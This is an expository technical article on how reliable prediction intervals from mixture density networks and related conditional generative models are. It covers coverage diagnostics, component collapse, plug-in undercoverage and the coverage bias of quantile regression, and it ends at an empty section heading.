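# Prediction intervals from mixture density networks and other conditional generative models: how reliable they are without a coverage guarantee

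## Density models, intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability, usually 90% or 95%. This probability is called the nominal level and written $1-\alpha$, so a 90% interval has $\alpha = 0.1$. One way to construct an interval is to train a conditional generative model, which takes an input $x$ and returns a probability distribution over the outcome $y$, either as a formula or as random samples. The interval is then a range chosen to contain $1-\alpha$ of that distribution's probability. Its coverage is how often new outcomes fall inside it, which may differ from the nominal level.

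A 90% prediction interval from a conditional density model sometimes contains about 90% of new outcomes, but often contains fewer. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the outcomes in its training data, without checking how many new outcomes fall inside the interval. The true share may be 90% or 75%, and the interval itself doesn't show which. The shortfall tends to be small when data are plentiful and the new cases resemble the old ones, and it grows when a flexible model has few data points to learn from. Held-out data can correct the shortfall on average across inputs, but getting the right share at each separate input is much harder.

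### When the average is a wrong answer

Ordinary regression with a neural network minimises squared error. At a given input, the expected squared error of a prediction $f(x)$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-y)^2 \mid x\big] = \big(f(x)-\mathbb E[y\mid x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[y\mid x].$$

The network can't change the variance, only shrink the other part of the expected squared error, which reaches zero when $f(x)$ equals the average outcome at $x$. A flexible network trained by least squares on unlimited data therefore learns the conditional average, as Bishop showed in *Mixture Density Networks* (1994), a technical report from Aston University.

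The average is a fair summary when the outcomes at $x$ cluster around one value. It fails in inverse problems, where the task is to infer a cause from its effect and several causes can have the same effect. Bishop's example is a robot arm with two links. The hand can reach many points in two ways, with the elbow up or down, but averaging the two sets of joint angles always straightens the elbow, which puts the hand in a different place.

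*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the outcome falls near $+a$ or near $-a$ with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0, where almost no outcome falls. In a similar test, $y$ was drawn evenly between −5 and 5, and models had to recover it from $x = y^2$ plus a little noise. The least-squares network predicted roughly 0 for every input, yet it had the lowest root-mean-square error in the comparison, 2.88, against 4.06 for a model whose distribution had a peak at each of the two right answers. More data would not have helped, since the average exactly minimises the loss.

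A least-squares network gives a crude predictive distribution, a normal distribution centered at $f(x)$ whose width is estimated from the residuals. Its prediction intervals have the same width at every input and are always a single unbroken range.

### The mixture density network

Bishop's remedy was a network that outputs the parameters of a distribution instead of a single value. In a mixture density network (MDN) the distribution is a weighted sum of $K$ bell curves:

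$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\,\mu_k(x),\,\sigma_k(x)^2\big).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k$ its width, and all of them change with the input. For a one-dimensional outcome the network has $3K$ raw outputs. The centres are raw outputs as they stand. The weights have to be positive and add up to one, and the widths have to be positive, so the other raw outputs, $a_k$ and $s_k$, go through a softmax and an exponential:

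$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}},\qquad \sigma_k=e^{s_k}.$$

The exponential keeps a component's width above zero, but the width can still get very close to zero, and there is a risk that a component will shrink onto a single training point.

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood, minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to what happened, summed over the $n$ training points:

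$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x_i)\,\mathcal N\big(y_i;\,\mu_k(x_i),\,\sigma_k(x_i)^2\big).$$

The gradient of the loss shows how the components settle on different target values. For each training point, let $\gamma_k$ be component $k$'s share of the total density there. The gradient with respect to the centre is $\gamma_k(\mu_k-y)/\sigma_k^2$, so each point mainly moves the component that already accounts for most of its density. The gradient with respect to $a_k$ is $\pi_k-\gamma_k$, so training raises a component's weight when $\gamma_k$ exceeds $\pi_k$. With one component and a fixed width, the loss reduces to squared error.

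Bishop tested an MDN on a small inverse problem. He took 1,000 evenly spaced values of $y$ between 0 and 1 and computed $x = y + 0.3\sin(2\pi y)$ plus uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Predicting $x$ from $y$ is easy, but an $x$ near 0.5 has three possible values of $y$, and a least-squares network trained to predict $y$ from $x$ fitted badly even after careful tuning. An MDN with three components recovered the shape of the data. One mixture weight dominated at $x=0.2$ and $x=0.8$, and all three were similar at $x=0.5$. Five components gave almost the same result.

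His other test was the robot arm, whose links were 0.8 and 0.2 long, with 1,000 training positions and 1,000 test positions. The network output joint angles, and the geometry of the arm determined where the hand ended up. The root-mean-square distance between the target and the point reached was 0.0578 for least squares and 0.0053 for an MDN with two components. Both errors are probably slightly too low because he also used the test set to choose which version of each network to keep, but the gap between them is far too large for that to explain.

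Neither experiment measured coverage, the share of new outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The robot test could not have detected poor coverage, because the arm needs only one good pair of angles, and the centre of the component with the largest weight is enough to supply it. If every $\sigma_k$ had been half its proper size, the hand would have gone to the same place. The 1994 experiments are therefore evidence about where the components are, but they provide little evidence about how wide the components should be.

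MDNs are still used for such problems. In *Inverse modelling of a laser-plasma accelerator*, Lenivenko, Beck and colleagues (2026) infer the gas pressure, laser strength and nitrogen concentration from a measured electron beam. Their networks have five components, with the same softmax and exponential, and were trained on 3,758 simulated beams. For about 65% of 9,846 test beams, the network returned two serious candidates for the settings, meaning that the second component had more than a fifth of the weight. The ambiguity is physical, because the two candidates produce beams that are hard to distinguish with realistic instruments.

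Normalizing flows and diffusion models are two other families of conditional generative model. A normalizing flow starts from a simple distribution, such as a standard normal, and transforms it into the outcome's distribution through a chain of invertible steps that depend on $x$. Because the steps are invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives the density at any $y$, so a flow can train on the same negative log-likelihood as an MDN. A diffusion model trains on real outcomes with noise added in many small steps and learns to reverse the steps, so it can turn pure noise into a plausible outcome for $x$. It usually yields samples but not a density that is easy to compute, so its intervals come from the spread of repeated draws. *pADAM* (2026), a diffusion model for physics problems, builds its intervals this way and then corrects them with held-out data.

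MDNs and flows are conditional density models that let us evaluate $p(y\mid x)$ at any point, which affects the kind of interval we can make.

### Reading an interval off a mixture

A central interval leaves $\alpha/2$ of the model's probability off each end. Its endpoints are quantiles of the cumulative distribution, which for a mixture is

$$F(y\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right),$$

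where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. There is no formula for the quantiles, but $F$ only ever rises, so repeated halving of a search range finds them quickly. Drawing a few thousand samples and sorting them also works, and it is the only step that a sample-only model needs.

A highest-density set contains the outcomes where the model's density is highest. R Documentation's *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels*, following the statistician Rob Hyndman, defines it as the set of all $y$ with $p(y\mid x)\ge c$, where $c$ is the largest cut-off that gives the set a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. O'Neill (2022) points out that finding this set amounts to finding a level set of the density. One can picture lowering a horizontal line across the density curve until the outcomes where the curve is above the line have a total probability of $1-\alpha$. To estimate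 $c$ numerically, one can draw many samples from the model, evaluate the density at each, and take the $\alpha$-quantile of those densities.

Take a mixture with a bump of weight 0.7 centred at 0 and a bump of weight 0.3 centred at 4, both of width 0.5. Its mean is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 1.9. At the 90% level:

| Summary | Range | Total length | Mixture's probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|
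| Central interval | −0.73 to 4.48 | 5.22 | 90% |
| Highest-density set | −0.93 to 0.93, and 3.34 to 4.66 | 3.18 | 90% |
| Mean ± 1.645 standard deviations | −1.93 to 4.33 | 6.25 | 92% |

Nearly half of the central interval lies in the gap between the bumps, a stretch of 2.4 units that holds 5% of the probability. The highest-density set leaves out the gap and is 39% shorter. However, it covers 94% of the big bump and only 81% of the small one, so it may not suit someone who worries most about the rarer outcome. It also depends on the scale of measurement, so switching from $y$ to $\log y$ changes which outcomes belong to it, whereas the endpoints of a central interval are just converted to their logs.

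The range in the bottom row, computed from a mean and a standard deviation, is the worst of the three. *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* had already proposed highest-density sets because intervals symmetric about the mean suit few forecasts other than those with one symmetric peak. The accelerator study found the same effect. When Lenivenko and colleagues built 90% intervals from the mean and variance of their mixtures, the intervals contained the true setting for 94 to 96% of test beams, because they stretched across both candidates and the empty space between them. Intervals sampled from the mixture itself had coverage much closer to nominal, at 70% for 68% intervals and 95% for 95% intervals.

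### Coverage and how to check it

The table's last column is about the model's own probability. Coverage measures how often actual outcomes fall inside the model's intervals. Let $C(x)$ be the interval or set at input $x$. Marginal coverage, $\Pr\{Y\in C(X)\}$, is the share of new outcomes inside their intervals, averaged over all inputs. Conditional coverage, $\Pr\{Y\in C(x)\mid X=x\}$, is the share at one input, or within one group of inputs. Undercoverage means that the share is below the nominal level.

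A model's prediction intervals can have exactly the right coverage on average but badly wrong coverage in particular cases. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe a simulated weather service. Each day, nature draws a state $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and issues that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The climatological 90% interval is always −2.33 to 2.33. It covers exactly 90% of outcomes over all days, but 98% on days when $\mu=0$, about 91% when $\mu=1$, and only 63% when $\mu=2$. It would therefore be a poor choice for anyone who needs the forecast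 mainly on extreme days.

The standard diagnostic is the probability integral transform (PIT), $u=F(y\mid x)$, which is the model's cumulative probability at the observed outcome. If the model is calibrated on average, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An outcome lies inside the central $1-\alpha$ interval exactly when $u$ is between $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$, so a flat histogram of PIT values means that central intervals have correct marginal coverage at every level. A U-shaped histogram, with too many values near 0 and 1, indicates that the predicted distributions are too narrow. The histogram does not determine the coverage of highest-density sets, which can have different endpoints.

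Uniform PIT values are necessary for an ideal forecast but far from sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days with four forecasters, including a climatological one, and all four histograms were essentially flat. Another of the four, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. Two of the students are biased in opposite directions and the third's forecasts are too spread out, so every forecast is wrong, yet the cumulative distribution of the PIT values differs from the uniform one by at most 0.0032.

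The ideal forecaster is sharper than the climatological one, meaning that its intervals or distributions are narrower. Its 90% interval is 3.29 wide and the climatological one is 4.65 wide, with the same marginal coverage. Sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so it doesn't show by itself that a forecast is good. A model can always look sharper by being overconfident. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

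Coverage measured on test cases is an estimate. On 1,000 independent test cases, an interval with a true coverage of 90% will usually show between 88% and 92%. The estimate carries over to new cases only under the assumption that the test cases and the new cases are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Readings from an instrument that drifts are not exchangeable, because the late readings differ systematically from the early ones. Exchangeability puts no condition on the shape of the distribution. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that conformal prediction, the best-known method for adjusting intervals on held-out data, requires only exchangeability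 for marginal coverage.

### Approximation, training and guarantees

Bishop wrote that an MDN with enough components and hidden units "can approximate as closely as desired any conditional density". This means that for a given density, some network, possibly an enormous one, has parameters that nearly reproduce it. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) notes that even this requires a regular enough target density and enough network capacity, and that explicit rates of convergence require "fairly restrictive assumptions". Bishop's result doesn't show how to find the right parameters or how many data points that takes, so it doesn't guarantee reliable intervals, though people sometimes read it that way.

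Unreliable intervals usually come from training on a finite sample of $n$ points. The expected negative log-likelihood equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and the model's. This divergence is zero only when the two agree, so with unlimited data the loss is lowest at the true density. But the training loss is an average over $n$ particular points, and a flexible network can lower it by concentrating probability around them, which leaves its distributions too narrow for new points. The choice of loss also matters on a finite sample. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) reports that pretrained models for tabular data differed in predictive performance when fine-tuned with different strictly proper scoring rules, even though the expected value of every such rule is lowest only at the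 true distribution.

Optimisation can also fail, even with ample data. In the $x=y^2$ test, Baattrup and colleagues trained a two-component MDN on 50,000 points. Two Gaussians are close to the true distribution over most of the range, but the network often ended up with effectively a single peak when it started from ordinary random values. It trained reliably only after they set the two starting centres by hand, at +1 and −1, which required knowing the distribution's shape in advance.

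A finite-sample guarantee is a proved statement about coverage that holds for the actual number of data points, not only in the limit of infinite data. Central intervals and highest-density sets computed from a trained network have no such guarantee, and a flat PIT histogram does not provide one. Baattrup and colleagues explain this in their comparison of calibration methods, where only the conformal procedure has a guarantee. It sets its cut-off from held-out data, and its marginal coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ if the data are exchangeable.

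The guarantee holds even when the density is poor, so correct coverage is not evidence that a model has the right distribution. In the same test, they also calibrated a network restricted to a single bell curve, which cannot represent two answers, and it reached its nominal coverage. Its 90% sets took up more than half of the range from −5 to 5, while the MDN's were a few times narrower and split into two pieces around the two right answers.

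Intervals can be reliable without a guarantee. In the accelerator study, the sampled intervals had close to nominal coverage with no correction. Lenivenko and colleagues also trained a normalizing flow on the same data. Its negative log-likelihood was much lower than the MDN's, by 0.72 per beam, but its coverage was almost identical, at 69% and 95%, because there was little coverage error left to correct. The test conditions were favorable, since the test beams came from the same simulator as the training beams, with the same assumed measurement noise. On a further 38 simulated settings, all at the low-pressure end of the range, the MDN's 68% intervals had coverage between 62% and 66%, but with so few settings a shortfall of that size could easily be chance.

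## A bell curve fitted to ten points

An MDN with one component and no input is a bell curve fitted to a list of numbers. Its coverage has an exact formula, so one can calculate the shortfall by hand.

Suppose that $n$ independent points $y_1,\dots,y_n$ come from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are unknown. Minimising the negative log-likelihood gives the sample mean and the root-mean-square distance from it:

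$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_i y_i,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-\hat\mu)^2 .$$

A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the fitted 90% interval is $\hat\mu\pm1.645\,\hat\sigma$.

### The exact coverage

Let $Y$ be the next point. The difference $Y-\hat\mu$ has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ comes from $Y$ itself and $\sigma^2/n$ from the error in $\hat\mu$. Let $S$ be the usual sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, so that $S=\hat\sigma\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$. The theorem behind the calculation appears in the University of Maryland's *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005), a set of lecture notes. The ratio

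$$T=\frac{Y-\hat\mu}{S\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

has a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which looks like a standard normal with heavier tails. The new point falls inside the fitted interval when $|Y-\hat\mu|\le1.645\,\hat\sigma$. Dividing both sides by $S\sqrt{1+1/n}$ gives

$$\text{coverage}=P\!\left(|t_{n-1}|\le1.645\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}}\right).$$

With ten points the cut-off is 1.488 and the coverage is 82.9%.

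| Points | Coverage of the fitted 90% interval | Width needed for 90% coverage, relative to the fitted interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 2.51 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.59 |
| 10 | 83% | 1.23 |
| 20 | 87% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89% | 1.02 |

The formula doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$, so the table holds for every normal distribution. For large $n$, the shortfall is about $65/n$ percentage points. Treating fitted parameters as the true ones is called the plug-in method. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, report that its coverage error is also of order $1/n$ for parametric models in general, under regularity conditions.

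### Where the missing seven points go

Both the width and the centre contribute to the shortfall. The width is too small on average because $\hat\mu$ minimises the sum of squared distances to the ten points, so that sum is smaller than the sum around the true mean. On average, $\hat\sigma^2$ is only nine tenths of $\sigma^2$. Replacing $\hat\sigma$ with $S$ corrects this bias and raises the coverage from 82.9% to 84.9%. The fitted interval also ignores the error in the centre. Multiplying the width by $\sqrt{1+1/n}$ accounts for that error and raises the coverage further, to 86.6%.

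The last 3.4 points are missing because $S$ varies from sample to sample, and underestimating the width lowers coverage more than overestimating it raises coverage. If the centre is right, an interval whose fitted width is 30% too small covers 75% of new points, 15 points below the 90% target, while one that is 30% too wide covers 97%, only 7 points above it. About a fifth of ten-point samples give a $\hat\sigma$ that is off by 30% or more. The 83% in the table is an average over possible samples, and the interval from one particular sample may cover much more or much less.

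The textbook correction replaces 1.645 with the matching cut-off of the t distribution:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{\alpha/2,\,n-1}\,S\sqrt{1+1/n}.$$

For ten points and a 90% interval, the cut-off is 1.833. If the data are normal, the coverage is then exactly 90% for any $\mu$ and $\sigma$. R. A. Fisher constructed this interval in 1935, although the name "prediction interval" seems to date from a 1953 paper by Proschan, according to Tian and colleagues. The corrected interval is the original fitted curve's 95.7% interval. So a model that is too narrow can still give a correct 90% interval if one knows which higher level to use.

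The calibration bootstrap finds that level by simulation. It draws a fake data set of $n$ points from the fitted model, refits the model to it, draws one more point from the original fit and records the refitted model's cumulative probability at that point. After many repetitions, the recorded values are used to adjust the nominal level. Tian and colleagues show that this is exact for families such as the normal, in which the parameters only shift and stretch a fixed shape. In other parametric models, it reduces the coverage error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. Averaging the refitted models' predicted distributions is simpler but leaves the error at order $1/n$.

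Plug-in intervals are still common where data are scarce. In meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, a standard interval for the effect in a new study treats the estimated variation between studies as known. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) notes that this interval's coverage can be substantially below nominal, particularly with few studies.

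A neural network with a million training points faces a similar problem, because it has to estimate a separate distribution at every input. *Inferring ocean transport statistics with probabilistic neural networks* (2023) notes that an MDN has too few data at any single input to rely on the large-sample properties of maximum likelihood. The network does borrow information from nearby inputs, so it has more than one point's worth of information about each curve. But it also has far more parameters to estimate than the two in a bell curve, and undercoverage tends to grow with the number of parameters, as linear quantile regression shows most clearly. The calibration bootstrap would apply in principle, but it would require training the network again for every fake data set.

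### The wrong shape

The t correction assumes that the data are normal. Suppose instead that half of the outcomes come from a bell curve centred at −1 and half from one centred at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With unlimited data, the best-fitting single bell curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1.005.

The bell curve's 90% interval runs from −1.65 to 1.65. Both bumps lie far inside it, so it covers practically every outcome. The 80% interval covers 99.8%. The 50% interval, from −0.68 to 0.68, falls in the nearly empty space between the bumps and covers about one outcome in 1,600. Actual coverage matches nominal coverage only near the 71% level, and is too low below that level and too high above it.

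Nearly all the PIT values fall around 0.16 and 0.84, which shows that the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. Someone who checked only the 90% interval would miss this and conclude that the model was cautious. That interval is also about five times as long as the true highest-density set.

More data would not help here, and neither would the t distribution, whose correction vanishes as $n$ grows. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a manual page for the agency's statistical software, describes the t-based interval as fairly robust to non-normal data, except when the departure from normality is severe, the sample is small, or the prediction is for a single future observation. A single observation involves no averaging that would smooth out the shape of the distribution.

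### A component that shrinks onto one point

A mixture of two bell curves would fit the two bumps perfectly, but maximum likelihood has a flaw with mixtures that it doesn't have with a single curve. Take ten distinct points and a mixture with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Fit the first component to all ten points, put the second component's centre exactly on $y_1$, and let its width $\sigma_2$ shrink. The density at $y_1$ is then at least

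$$\frac{0.1}{\sigma_2\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

which grows without bound as $\sigma_2$ goes to zero. The other nine points still get 0.9 times the first component's density, so each loses at most $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$ of log-likelihood, or 0.95 in all. Every tenfold narrowing of the second component adds 2.3 at $y_1$. The gain soon exceeds the loss and never stops growing, so the training loss has no minimum. A single bell curve can't exploit this, because narrowing it onto $y_1$ would drive the density at the other points to zero much faster.

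Even an MDN with one component can collapse if the network is flexible enough to predict a mean exactly equal to a training outcome and a variance close to zero at that input alone.

To see what collapse does to coverage, suppose that at some input the collapsed components have total weight $w$, and that the other components, rescaled to add up to one, match the true distribution exactly. A new outcome has almost no chance of landing on a spike. But the 90% highest-density set takes in the spikes first, because the density is highest there, and they use up $w$ of the 0.9 that the set has to hold. The remaining $0.9-w$ comes from the good components, which have total weight $1-w$ in the model. The share of new outcomes inside the set is

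$$\frac{0.9-w}{1-w}=1-\frac{0.1}{1-w}.$$

The coverage is 89% for $w=0.1$ and 80% for $w=0.5$. A central interval has the same coverage if all the spikes lie between its endpoints.

Coverage falls less than the training loss suggests. The training loss can fall without limit, while the loss on new data rises by only $\ln\frac{1}{1-w}$ per point, or 0.105 for $w=0.1$. The formula probably underestimates this rise for real networks, because a network that has memorised some points is likely to have made its remaining components too narrow as well.

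Collapse also happens on very large data sets. In *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how long a user will watch a short video, using a data set of 282 million interactions. Each network output one exponential component for quick skips and between 3 and 12 bell curves. They counted a bell curve as collapsed if its width was below a thousandth of the scaled range, which is 0.18 seconds. In an earlier model that they reproduced, 9% of the bell curves had collapsed with 3 bell curves per network and 13% with 12. Their own redesign had no collapse with 3 or 6, but 11% with 9 and 48% with 12. These percentages ignore the components' weights, so they don't give $w$, and a collapsed component with almost no weight does almost no harm to coverage.

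Their remedy is a penalty on the component widths. For each component, let $r$ be its variance divided by the variance of watch times for videos of similar length. The penalty is $\tfrac12(r-\ln r-1)$, which is zero at $r=1$ and grows as $r$ moves away from 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, no component collapsed at any of the four mixture sizes. This result is empirical, because the training loss still has no lower bound in principle. As a component narrows onto a training point, the likelihood gain there grows like $\ln(1/\sigma)$, while the penalty there grows only like $(0.1/K)\ln(1/\sigma)$, where $K$ is the number of components. The penalty probably works because a network gives similar widths to similar inputs, so a component that narrows to fit one point is also penalized at many others.

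The width penalty may also bias intervals in the other direction, because it pulls each component's width towards the spread of a whole group of videos. Gulevskaia and colleagues selected models by how well they ranked videos, and left a fuller evaluation of calibration and sharpness to future work.

### Regularisation and priors

The usual defence against overfitting in the 1990s was early stopping, which means checking the loss on a separate validation set during training and keeping the network from when that loss was lowest. Hjorth (1999), in the technical report *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, suspected that this method suits MDNs badly, because the weights, centres and widths are unlikely to reach their best values at the same time. Early stopping also holds back data that could have been used for training.

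Hjorth and Nabney (1999), in a shorter paper also titled *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, spaced the centres evenly across the range of outcomes, gave every component the same fixed width so that none could collapse, and let the network learn only the mixture weights. They then added a penalty on large network parameters and set its strength from the training data using a Bayesian procedure called the evidence framework, which estimates how many parameters the data determine and adjusts the penalty to match.

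They tested it on a noisier version of Bishop's S-shaped inverse problem, with 300 training points. To score a prediction, they put the predicted $y$ back into the known formula and compared the result with the true $x$. The average error was 0.00073 for the regularised network with 30 components and 0.00458 for an ordinary MDN with three. The ordinary MDN's error also depended heavily on its random starting values and was about 20 times larger in one run than in another. Hjorth nevertheless called the differences marginal and judged that all the models worked well. On satellite measurements of sea winds, the regularised network gave results similar to early stopping and needed no validation set.

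These experiments give little evidence about intervals. Like Bishop's robot arm test, the S-curve test checks only where the model's main peak is, and the wind results were likelihoods. The fixed component width also limits how narrow an interval can be, so the model must overcover wherever the true distribution is narrower than one component. The procedure sets the penalty in a Bayesian way, but it predicts from a single best set of network parameters, so it is a plug-in method like the fitted bell curve. Hjorth and Nabney's later *Bayesian training of mixture density networks* extended the regularisation to MDNs whose centres and widths can change.

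A fuller Bayesian treatment averages the predictions over many parameter settings, weighted by how well each fits the data and by a prior, a distribution over settings chosen in advance. Averaging makes the spikes much less harmful. The density at $y_1$ grows like $1/\sigma_2$, but the range of centres that achieves it shrinks in proportion to $\sigma_2$, so settings with a very narrow spike contribute little to the average, even though maximising the likelihood would select them. Averaging also allows for the uncertainty in the width and centre, which the plug-in interval ignores. For the single bell curve, Tian and colleagues prove that a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$ gives intervals with exactly nominal coverage, whatever the true $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Their proof relies on the shift-and-stretch structure, which an MDN doesn't have.

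Choosing a prior for a network is hard because it is unclear what a given distribution over its parameters implies about outcomes. Lhéritier and Filippone (2025), in *Unconditionally Calibrated Priors for Beta Mixture Density Networks*, let the user state the prior in terms of outcomes instead. A smooth invertible map sends the outcomes to the range from 0 to 1, where the network models them with a flexible mixture of Beta distributions. They prove that the untrained network's prediction, averaged over the prior, equals the density that the map defines. If the user picks a map that matches the overall distribution of outcomes, the model therefore starts from that distribution.

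The word "calibrated" in the title refers to this starting point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a 90% interval from the trained model will contain 90% of new outcomes. In theory, exact Bayesian averaging has the right coverage on average if the true relationship is drawn from the same prior, but a real data set may not meet that condition, and the averaging over a network's parameters is itself an approximation. Lhéritier and Filippone report performance competitive with the state of the art on standard benchmarks, which is evidence that the prior doesn't harm prediction. Whether the intervals contain the stated share of outcomes has to be measured separately, as a comparison on 57 tabular datasets does for ordinary MDNs.

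## Linear quantile regression with ten observations per parameter

The exact formula for the bell curve applies to a model with two parameters and no inputs. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shortfall in coverage for a model with many inputs. This model undercovers even though it has the same form as the true relationship and the training points far outnumber its parameters.

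Linear quantile regression estimates a quantile of the outcome, such as the value that 90% of outcomes at $x$ fall below, without estimating the density. The quantiles at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ are the endpoints of a central interval.

### The pinball loss

Quantile regression replaces squared error with the pinball loss. If the prediction is $q$, an outcome $y$ costs

$$\ell_\tau(y-q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q.\end{cases}$$

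At $\tau=0.9$, an outcome one unit above the prediction adds 0.9 to the loss, and an outcome one unit below it adds 0.1. If a share $F$ of the outcomes at some input lies below the prediction $q$, raising $q$ slightly increases the loss on those outcomes and reduces it on the rest, so the expected loss changes at the rate $(1-\tau)F-\tau(1-F)=F-\tau$. The expected loss falls while $F$ is below $\tau$ and rises once $F$ exceeds $\tau$, so its minimum is at the $\tau$-quantile. Like the negative log-likelihood, this loss is minimized by the correct prediction when data are unlimited.

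### A 90% quantile that covers 86%

Bai and colleagues take $d$ independent standard normal inputs and let $y=w\cdot x+z$, where the noise $z$ does not depend on the inputs and can have any smooth distribution. The true $\tau$-quantile is then $w\cdot x+z_\tau$, where $z_\tau$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the noise. This is linear in the inputs, so linear quantile regression can represent it exactly. The regression estimates $d$ slopes and an intercept by minimising the average pinball loss over the training set, with no penalty on large parameters.

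The theorem lets $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed, small ratio. For any $\tau$ above one half, the share of new outcomes below the learned quantile converges to a value below $\tau$, approximately

$$\tau-\left(\tau-\tfrac12\right)\frac dn .$$

With $\tau=0.9$ and ten observations per input, the formula gives coverage of $0.9-0.4\times0.1=0.86$. This coverage doesn't depend on the noise distribution or on $n$ alone, so more data won't help if the number of inputs grows in proportion. A normal distribution fitted to 1,000 points loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of coverage, whereas a linear quantile regression with 100 inputs and 1,000 points loses four points.

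Classical theory does not reveal this shortfall because it keeps $d$ fixed as $n$ grows, so $d/n$ and the shortfall both go to zero. Other finite-sample results bounded the size of the coverage error without showing its direction.

### Why the errors do not cancel

The learned slopes are slightly wrong, so the learned quantile is too high at some inputs and too low at others. Because the inputs are symmetric around zero, errors of $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally common, and one might expect their effects on coverage to cancel.

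Equal errors above and below the true 90% quantile don't cancel in their effect on coverage. The density of a single-peaked distribution falls in the upper tail, so there are more outcomes just below the quantile than just above it. For standard normal noise, the 90% quantile is 1.28. A learned quantile that is 0.5 too high covers 96.3% of outcomes, a gain of 6.3 points, while one that is 0.5 too low covers 78.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. The average of the two is 87.3%. Errors in the width of the bell curve had the same lopsided effect.

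A Taylor expansion gives the size of the loss. Write $p$ for the noise density at $z_\tau$, $p'$ for its slope there (negative in the upper tail) and $\delta(x)$ for the error of the learned quantile at $x$. Then

$$\text{coverage}\approx\tau+p\,\mathbb E[\delta]+\tfrac12\,p'\,\mathbb E[\delta^2].$$

The slope errors don't affect $\mathbb E[\delta]$, which comes from the intercept alone, but they add about $\frac dn\,\tau(1-\tau)/p^2$ to $\mathbb E[\delta^2]$. For normal noise, $\tau=0.9$ and $d/n=0.1$, this is 0.29, so the learned quantile is typically off by half a standard deviation of the noise, which lowers coverage by 3.3 percentage points. The intercept also comes out slightly low, which accounts for the remaining 0.7 points.

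For other noise distributions, the intercept's error can be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues' formula splits it into two parts. One depends on the shape of the noise and, to this order, exactly offsets the loss from the slopes. The other is always $-(\tau-\frac12)\,d/n$, so the final result is the same for every noise distribution.

They also prove a more general result about the slopes alone. If the intercept is exactly right and $\tau$ is above three quarters, any estimate of the slopes with a small enough error undercovers, by an amount at least proportional to the squared error. The inputs must be symmetric and without heavy tails, but they need not be normal. The noise can be wider at some inputs than at others, provided that it is symmetric and single-peaked. The result holds however the slopes were estimated, so it is relevant beyond quantile regression.

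Counting training points also gives 86%. A fitted quantile plane passes exactly through as many training points as it has parameters, so with $n=1{,}000$ and $d=100$ it passes through 101. Solving the regression gives every training point a weight, which is $0.9$ for points above the plane, $-0.1$ for points below it, and a value in between for points on it. The weights add up to zero. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the sign of a point's weight shows which side of the plane the point would fall on if one refitted the plane without it.

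Suppose that the weights of the 101 points on the plane are spread evenly between $-0.1$ and $0.9$, which is a reasonable approximation when $d/n$ is small. For all the weights to add up to zero, about 850 points must lie below the plane and 50 above it. Of the 101 points on the plane, only about ten have negative weights and would fall below a plane fitted without them. So a plane fitted without a given point covers it about 86% of the time, which estimates the coverage of new outcomes. Coverage on the training data is about 95% if points on the plane count as covered and 85% if they don't.

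### Simulations, and what happens with more inputs than data

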